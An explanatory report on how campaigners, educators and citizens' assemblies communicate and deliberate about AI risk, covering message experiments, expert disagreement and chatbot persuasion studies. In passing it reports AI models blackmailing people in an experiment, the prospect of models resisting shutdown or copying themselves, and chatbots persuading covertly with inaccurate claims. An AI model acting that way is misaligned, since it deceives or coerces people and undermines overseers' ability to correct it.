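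Most participants had not heard of the break-in before the session, which may help explain why Quinnipiac's figures on AI and daily life hardly moved after the break-in. But Engagious made other changes to the script between the rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not persuaded users who felt no less clever, and it admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Because the groups were small and several things changed at once, nobody can be sure how much of the difference between the rounds was due to the break-in.

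To win support for safety rules, Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing the break-in, then future catastrophes, and finally proposing the rules. But participants in the first round supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the frightening part of the script may have been unnecessary for those policies.

News coverage that September suggested another way the two approaches might help each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the backlash against AI had centred on tangible concerns such as power bills and lost jobs until Jacob Coxon warned of extinction. Fortune (2026) argued that his warning spread because that backlash already existed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023, few people were angry about AI, and he had only his arguments and reputation to rely on. Fortune's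 explanation is plausible, but AI had also become far more capable by 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed Washington. Either of these could explain the stronger response.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, run on Prolific in 2024, mainly tested the critics' fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Besides the catastrophe and control groups, one group saw headlines about present harms and another saw headlines about AI's benefits. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of *present* harms, such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group.

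| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 Americans | Whether AI could cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | How likely they were | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| May, same people | How large their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| June, 4,800 Americans | Whether AI could cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
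| June, same people | Whether AI could cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| June, same people | How likely they were | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| June, same people | How large their impact would be | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. The correction matters because, with that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

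If extinction talk distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although most of those are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just over the threshold for significance. When the larger June experiment repeated the question, the change was slightly positive. The average of the two results, weighted by sample size, is a fall of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect on this measure is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

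Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. An event that threatened humanity's survival would plainly be worse than biased software, so some participants may not have read the question literally and may instead have rated how seriously they took the idea.

The experiments also cannot settle the critics' wider complaint, which is about institutions. A person can give two dangers high scores without lowering either one, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate that by tracking grants and parliamentary hearings over several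 years.

### Fear, hope and vivid stories

The same danger can also sound hopeless or manageable. Johanna ran an experiment on this for a master's dissertation at Oxford and summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, all of which explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

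| What people answered | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk? | The fear article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them |
| Should there be a six-month pause on some AI development? | The fear article raised support most |
| Do you intend to read or talk about the risks in the next six months? | Both the fear and hope articles raised intentions slightly |

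On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Those who read the hope article supported regulation most on average, but the difference between them and readers of the other two articles could easily be due to chance.

People supported regulation more if they thought it would work, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. That makes sense, since a frightened person who thinks regulators are useless has little reason to want more regulation. But nobody randomly assigned these beliefs or feelings, so people who already trusted regulators may have said both that regulation would work and that they wanted it.

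Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles could have produced the results. The last question measured only whether people intended to learn more. A researcher could have offered a link to a balanced guide, counted who opened it, and then checked what they had learned.

Campaigners can also make a danger vivid by describing one person it has hurt. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues describe a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Half the stories followed a single victim and the others gave statistics about many. All the stories raised concern, but those about one victim raised it slightly more (a difference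 of 0.06 on the study's measure). Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this accounted for nearly all the difference in concern.

That study measured people's concern, but not which policies they supported or whether they wanted to learn more. The most compelling story, and the only one set in the future, was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. So a campaigner can tell a compelling story about a victim of a danger that has not happened yet, although an invented victim is not evidence that it will happen.

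A story about a single victim also doesn't tell readers how common a harm is, while a statistic can. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge an event to be frequent when an example comes easily to mind. This may work well for making AI a political priority, but it takes advantage of a mistake that a message meant to inform would correct. A campaigner could tell the story and then give the best available figure for how often such harm occurs.

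### The costs of alarm

Fear can make people give up. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone whatever anybody does has no more reason to sign a petition than someone who thinks it is harmless. The best evidence about this comes from research on climate messages. Stanford researchers tested 17 kinds on 31,324 Americans and found that positive messages drove collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The finding may not apply to AI, since people have heard about climate change for decades and may be tired of warnings.

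In the Oxford study, people who read the fear article were more willing to learn about the danger and support a pause, so one frightening article did not seem to make them fatalistic. The result is also evidence against the idea that people dismiss messages about their own deaths. But they were only stating intentions, minutes after reading, and fatalism could take months of such articles to develop. Sherman says the task is now less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

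Alarm can also damage a campaigner's credibility. Readers in the Oxford study found the fear article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos ControlAI made with creators had titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Such a title may attract people who would never open a policy paper, but it may also put off others who take it for a scam, and the view count leaves out anyone who didn't click.

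Campaigners who predict disaster by a certain date can lose credibility when that date passes. Axios reported that after Coxon resigned, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. If the true figure is 10%, a campaigner who announces that AI *will* kill everyone within ten years has a 90% chance of being proved wrong, even though the danger was real and may still be growing. A campaigner who says there is a 10% chance can repeat the warning in the eleventh year without having to explain a failed prediction.

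The most serious worry is that somebody will decide preventing extinction justifies violence. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. They reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public Discord forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

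His posts show that he had encountered the argument about extinction, but not that it caused the attack. Millions of people have heard the same argument without attacking anyone, and a forum that anyone can join may attract people who are already considering violence. The messages may still have had some influence. An attack takes only one person in several million, and no survey experiment could detect an effect that rare.

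Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that you might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most climate campaigners do not say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within ten years.

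Leading with everyday grievances does not remove the danger either. Transformer found that many of the people who cheered the attack online were outside the AI safety movement, and it links their reaction to widespread anger at billionaires and a feeling of powerlessness. Within two days, police had arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

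Campaigners have more control over what they tell people to do about a danger. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips emerged. In them, he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down once it understood the risk.

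## Can education help people judge AI risk for themselves?

To check personally whether an AI model would resist a shutdown, someone would need access to the model, a lot of computing power and enough training to interpret the results. Hardly anyone has all three, and no school course will change that. Education can still teach people how to choose between experts who disagree, and how to recognise the questions that experts have no special right to answer.

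### Choosing between experts

Philosophers have studied how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered five kinds of evidence:

- *Arguments.* A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's evidence is sound, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman warns that a skilled debater can fake this.
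- *Agreement.* Other experts may side with one of the two.
- *Credentials.* Degrees and professional ratings show what other experts think of someone's competence.
- *Interests.* In a study of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of the reports that nonprofits sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
- *Track record.* Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will darken Santa Fe, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the astronomer was right.

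Agreement among experts is often weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Ana, who puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 10%, hears a warning from an expert who is three times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, or 25%. Then a second expert agrees. If he is just as reliable and did his own research, her odds triple again and she reaches 50%. If he believes whatever the first expert believes, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 25%. If he checked the first expert's reasoning, and would agree 80% of the time if the danger is real and 40% if it is not, her odds double to 6 to 9, or 40%. So how many people signed the CAIS statement matters less than how many of them worked out their view for themselves.

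In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turned similar ideas into a checklist for anyone with a high school education and access to the web. Anderson advises giving most weight to scientists who publish in the field and whose work other experts rely on, and distrusting anyone who quotes selectively, misrepresents opponents or avoids peer review. The checklist also includes how people respond to criticism. For example, a man might claim that no fossils show one species changing into another. If a palaeontologist then lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales and he just repeats his claim, a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered her.

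Anderson's last test is consensus. She says laypeople should accept the view of trustworthy experts once they overwhelmingly agree, even if a few dissent, and suspend judgment until then. She tried this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia, and quickly found a review of published research in which 75% of papers accepted or assumed that humans were warming the planet and none rejected it.

### Can these tests settle the dispute over extinction?

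Geoffrey Hinton warns that AI might cause human extinction, but Yann LeCun has dismissed the fear as absurd.

| Test | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing | Shared the same award |
| Interests | Left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely | Was Meta's chief AI scientist when he dismissed the danger |
| Successful predictions | Backed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, when most researchers doubted them | Did the same |
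| Failed predictions | Said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years | Said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it |
| Agreement | Hundreds of experts signed the CAIS statement | Many others think the danger is remote |

A layperson can't choose between Hinton and LeCun on expertise. Their interests give slightly more reason to trust Hinton, since he gave up a job and LeCun's employer stood to lose from strict regulation. But warnings can bring a scientist fame. Goldman also points out that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders can hardly detect this. Researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophes often depend on donors who fear such catastrophes.

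Hinton's and LeCun's track records are of limited help. Hinton overestimated what AI could do within a few years and LeCun underestimated it, but someone could be good at such predictions and bad at predicting whether AI will escape human control. The public can check an astronomer's prediction by watching for the eclipse, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to see that Hinton was right. Predictions about intermediate steps are more useful. For example, both men could say now whether they expect that by 2030 an independent evaluator will have found an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and laypeople could compare their answers with the result.

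AI researchers disagree about how large the danger from AI is. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave very different estimates, so by Anderson's advice a layperson should suspend judgment on the question.

The 2024 critique *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that people reliably end up with better justified beliefs by judging the experts instead of the issue. The Hinton case supports that doubt when both experts are highly qualified, but the tests are better at ruling out bad sources. A YouTuber who reads a script for a funder she won't name fails the test of interests. A campaigner who keeps quoting the 96% blackmail rate after someone has explained how the researchers set up the experiment fails in the same way as the man with the fossils.

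People also have to want to use the tests. Anderson thinks most Americans could apply them but many don't. She blames irresponsible mass media, social circles divided along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings challenge their values. A lesson on judging experts would not remove these problems, and many people simply follow the leaders they already like.

### What citizens can decide for themselves

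People who suspend judgment about the size of the danger still have to decide what to do about it. A government that waits for consensus is choosing to let development continue in the meantime, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is wise.

Part of that disagreement is about values. Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgments their work involves, and that ordinary people in a democracy are entitled to criticise those judgments. Applied to AI, this suggests a rough division of labour in which people rely on experts for technical questions but can judge questions of value themselves.

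| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can today's models copy themselves to another computer? | Experts, by testing them |
| How likely are people to lose control of AI by 2040? | Experts, though they disagree widely |
| Would an international limit on AI training be enforceable? | Experts on computing, intelligence and diplomacy |
| How long a delay in new medicines would be worth accepting to make a catastrophe less likely? | Citizens |
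| Should companies, governments or voters have the final say over releasing a dangerous model? | Citizens, with advice on what each could do in practice |

Questions of fact and questions of value are often mixed together. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 AI models would be dangerous to release. A strict safety test would stop nine of them but also block 20 harmless models, while a lenient one would stop six and block only three harmless models. Engineers can estimate those numbers, but whether stopping three more dangerous models is worth blocking 17 more harmless ones depends on how bad the harm would be and what people would lose by going without the harmless models. If engineers choose the test on their own, they make that value judgment for everyone, and it will look like a technical detail.

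A person who knows this can take part in the argument without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right. One person might reason that, because experts disagree, it isn't safe to treat the chance of catastrophe as zero, and that even a 1% chance is too much for private companies to impose on everyone else. Another might accept the same 1% chance for the sake of faster medical research, and neither would be making a factual mistake.

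### What civic education on AI risk would teach

Douglas (2021), in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, argues that science is a continuing process of gathering and criticising evidence rather than a store of facts, and that understanding this process should be central to what citizens learn. This approach suits AI especially well because facts about particular models go out of date within months.

Training people to use AI is a different job, although the two overlap.

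| Topic | Training to use AI | Civic education on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | How to check an answer before relying on it | Who should be liable when a false answer hurts someone |
| How AI learns | How to get better results from a model | Why developers can't fully predict what a trained model will do |
| AI at work | Which tasks to hand over | Who gains and who loses, and whether the state should step in |
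| Safety tests | Which products have passed | What a test can miss, and who should set the pass mark |

A lesson might begin with the blackmail experiment. Students would read the headline figure, then learn how the researchers set up the test. They would discuss what they can still conclude from the result, since a model that blackmails someone when cornered is not harmless. Then they would argue about whether companies should have to publish such tests. The teacher could mark them on how accurately they use the evidence and how fairly they describe the other side, but not on which side they take.

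### What existing programmes say about risk

The EU's AI Act includes a duty on "AI literacy", but it is mostly about using AI. The Act originally required companies and other organisations that develop or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. A weaker duty took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that organisations now have only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

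The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms, and covers "affected persons" as well as organisations, but the duty applies only to staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf. A bank has to support the education of a clerk who uses AI to assess loans, but not of a customer whose loan it refuses or a voter who wants to know whether such systems should exist.

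*AI literacy*, a page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, suggests what workplace training might contain. Staff would first learn how AI works and what its general opportunities and risks are, perhaps through role play, then study the risks of the systems they use, and finally cover the needs of their own jobs. The page mentions democratic control in passing, but most of its advice concerns safe and productive use, including how literate staff help organisations exploit AI's "undisputed potential". It never mentions loss of control or disagreement among experts. This focus is reasonable for workplace training, but it is a good reason not to count the training as civic education.

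Elements of AI is closer to civic education. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched the free online course in 2018 to explain AI to ordinary citizens, and more than a million people have signed up. Its original chapter on AI's effects on society covered biased algorithms, faked images, privacy and work. The chapter also called it naive to think that a conscious superintelligence could emerge by accident from AI research, on the grounds that AI methods rest on principles that people understand and data that people supply.

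The course is probably good at correcting the belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. But it presented one side of an unresolved dispute about extinction as settled, and a course that taught students to expect extinction would have the same fault. Its argument against the risk was also weak, because people could lose control of AI even if it isn't conscious, and understanding how training works doesn't necessarily let them predict what a trained model will do.

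### Does knowing more make people more worried?

There is very little evidence of what people learn from AI courses and staff training. The AI Act doesn't require organisations to test their staff. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record the content and length of their training and who took part, and evaluate whether it met its aims, but they don't have to publish the results. Enrolment figures for an online course count the people who started it and don't measure what they learned. There seems to be no published trial that gave a randomly chosen group a balanced course on AI risk and then measured what they had learned.

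Surveys comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less give mixed results. Harvard students who had taken a class on AI agreed more with the CAIS statement, but AI experts are far more hopeful than the public, and in the Clearer Thinking survey, how much people thought they knew about AI had almost no relation to how worried they were. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more eager to use it, because it seemed more magical to them.

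These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a different kind of knowledge. Learning how a chatbot works may make someone less impressed by it, while learning why a model might resist shutdown may make them more worried. None of the surveys can show how a course would affect someone who had not chosen to take it.

The forecasters who argued for eight weeks came to understand their opponents without agreeing with them, and a successful school course might have the same result. A campaigner on either side might call that a failure, but the students would understand a disagreement that most adults know only from headlines.

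### Chatbots as teachers

Few schools have a teacher who could run such a course, but most students can already talk to a chatbot. It can answer each person's questions at length, notice misunderstandings and start again, much like the private conversation that Vaughan thought best for conveying a complicated idea. It can also correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. After a drop of that size, someone who started in the middle of a group would believe the theory less strongly than about two-thirds of the group.

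Unfortunately, chatbots can use the same skills to argue for almost anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point.

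The AI's claims were often inaccurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

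*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

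| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI, held to human typing speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

AI also raised over three times as much for charity as canvassers did when participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Its advantage in changing opinions came mostly from saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

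For teaching, the most worrying result is that people could barely tell when the AI was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people suspected their partner of making things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. A school would therefore learn very little by asking students whether a chatbot had taught them much about AI risk. It would have to test them on facts, including those the chatbot had got wrong.

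Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a student's view of AI risk came from one impressive conversation, it might also fade within months.

### Hidden persuasion and the classroom

People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot are not typical chatbot users. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their minds. A third group used only the normal chatbot.

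Covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a very small shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbots said little about basic income. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw their chatbot mention it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did come up, it was usually a brief aside. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it.

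This is reassuring about companies that might secretly slant their chatbots' everyday answers, at least on a single issue. But a teacher who tells students to discuss AI risk with a chatbot removes the obstacle that protected the voters. In a smaller test that resembles this, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or quietly favourable to social media. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week covert campaign, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

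A chatbot teaching about AI risk also comes from a company with a stake in the subject. The choice of model matters too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which the leading companies' models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Some models were much more persuasive than others, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Students could put the same question to chatbots from two companies and compare the answers. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies train their models on much of the same text. Goldman made the same point about experts who copy each other.

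Teachers can reduce these dangers by changing what they ask the chatbot to do. They could have it give the best case on each side in a few claims, with sources that students have to open and check. Students learn more about AI risk by checking three claims than by reading 37 and believing them all, though reading more may well make them feel better informed. Teachers could also have students do the explaining while the chatbot points out gaps.

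## What do citizens conclude when they deliberate about AI?

Since 2023, organisers in Switzerland, Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere have brought ordinary people together to question experts and argue about AI. These groups mostly wanted people to keep control of the AI they use, with clear rules for it at work, at school and in advertising. None met mainly to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so there is very little evidence of what citizens would conclude about that.

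### How a deliberation works

In a citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot hears evidence, argues, writes recommendations, and votes on them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample also receives a balanced briefing and can question experts, but participants don't have to agree on anything. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, and the result is the change in their answers. An assembly can propose policies that nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire, while a deliberative poll is better at showing how many people changed their minds, especially if a control group answers the questionnaires without attending.

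If a government asked an assembly what to do about the pace of AI development, the organisers could influence the result at every step, deliberately or not.

| Step | What happens | How organisers could steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An authority says what the group should decide | Ask how to speed up AI safely, which rules out slowing it down |
| Selection by lot | Organisers invite random people and draw members from those who volunteer | Advertise a chance to explore exciting technology, which attracts enthusiasts |
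| Balancing | They adjust the draw to match the population on traits such as age and education | Ignore what volunteers already think of AI |
| Briefing | Members read or watch an introduction | Describe the benefits in detail and the dangers in a paragraph |
| Witnesses | Experts speak and answer questions | Invite three people who build AI and one who fears it |
| Discussion | Facilitators share out speaking time in small groups | Move on quickly from awkward subjects |
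| Voting | Members choose between proposals | Merge proposals, or limit how many can pass |
| Response | The authority says what it will do | Publicise only the proposals it already liked |

Organisers usually balance an assembly with a weighted lottery. If 60 graduates and 40 other people volunteer for an assembly of 20, and 30% of the population are graduates, the assembly needs 6 graduates and 14 others. Organisers give each graduate a 10% chance of selection and everyone else a 35% chance. This corrects the share of graduates, but the non-graduates who volunteered may still be far more interested in AI than those who didn't.

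### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such events, designed the process. According to the final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. A questionnaire about AI was completed by 734 people, and 177 of them, about one in 40 of those invited, volunteered for all four days.

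The organisers chose the assembly's 40 members by weighted lottery. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the assembly. People well to the right politically made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. The questionnaire also asked for opinions of AI, but the report does not compare the members' answers with those of the other respondents.

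Before the assembly met, the 734 respondents were split almost evenly on AI's impact on society (37% positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral), but they agreed more about specific dangers.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses such as hacking | 81% |
| Difficulty telling real information from AI-generated content | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
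| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased decisions | 50% |

Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting personal data was the most common choice, at 68%. Roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, an estimate based on that option's share of all answers.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre party and one Green, then discussed regulation and national control of digital technology. On the second day, participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, then voted on which issues mattered most, which produced eight groups of issues. On the third day, they merged some groups, dropped one as a separate theme and kept five. They spent the last day writing proposals and voting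 on them, with the text on a large screen so that everyone could check the edits.

| Issue | Examples of what the assembly proposed |
|---|---|
| Role of the state | A federal office for AI, and lasting funding for AI research |
| Access and education | Public awareness courses, and more money for sport, theatre and other ways to meet in person |
| Work | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help with changing careers |
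| Origin of content | A label for human creations, and stronger copyright |
| Responsible practice | An independent audit body, and a federal task force on cybercrime |

The report gives the number of proposals as 20, although its English translation lists 19. None deals directly with losing control of AI. Members did ask in their preamble for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, with the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master", and an audit body might help catch dangerous models. But none of the talks described in the report was about loss of control. Members may have thought Switzerland could do little about superintelligence, or perhaps nobody explained the argument to them. The voting could also have removed the subject, since a danger that every member ranked sixth would not have made a list of five.

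The proposal on research funding names EPFL, the assembly's host, as a possible recipient. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this doesn't rule out the team's influence, because people can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out. Members may equally have arrived trusting universities, as 57% of the survey's respondents did, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies.

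In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The survey had no control group, and the report includes no test of what members had learned and mentions no government response. In February 2026 the organisers were still exploring how to bring the proposals into political debate.

### Stanford's deliberative polls

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, some for Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products.

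*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots held in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in small groups to discuss 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Software managed the queue to speak, encouraged quiet people to contribute and stepped in when someone was rude. Each group also wrote questions for a panel of experts. A control group of 1,108 people only filled in the questionnaires.

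The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another forum for Meta in November 2025, this time about AI glasses that can record their surroundings. The Lab (2026) reports these changes among 319 Americans.

| Opinion or knowledge question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I should control when AI glasses record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
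| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Knew what "frontier AI" means | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Knew what an AI "hallucination" is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Support for government control in public rose by about seven points, while opposition fell by only two and the share with no opinion fell by seven. The discussion therefore seems mostly to have helped undecided people form a view. The average rating barely moved, and the change could be due to chance. By contrast, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Some participants made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need glasses to interpret their surroundings without constantly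 asking permission.

Participants learned new terms but not much about how AI works. An assembly on loss of control would have to teach this better, because the argument that it could happen depends on how developers train AI. The published report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so readers can't tell how much of any change would have happened anyway.

In the same month, Stanford held an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with 503 people in the United States and India. The participating companies were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were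 more open to using agents for these if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them. Stanford's summary gives no figures for opinions before and after the forum.

A deliberation in October 2025 had an agenda closer to legislation. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about people. The topics included work, healthcare, housing and legal responsibility. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67 people.

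### Why did people leave more positive about AI?

More participants said AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before in every Meta AI forum for which Stanford has published that comparison.

| Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
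| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The 2024 forum was about AI agents. Nearly 900 people took part, with a control group of 1,033 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

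One explanation is that people learned what AI could do for them. Another is that the agenda focused on improving useful products, and people who spend a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave have little reason to think about extinction. The events also introduced people to the products. In the United States, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose from 59.5% to 71.3% around the 2023 forum, and in Turkey it rose from nearly 70% to 84% in 2024, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

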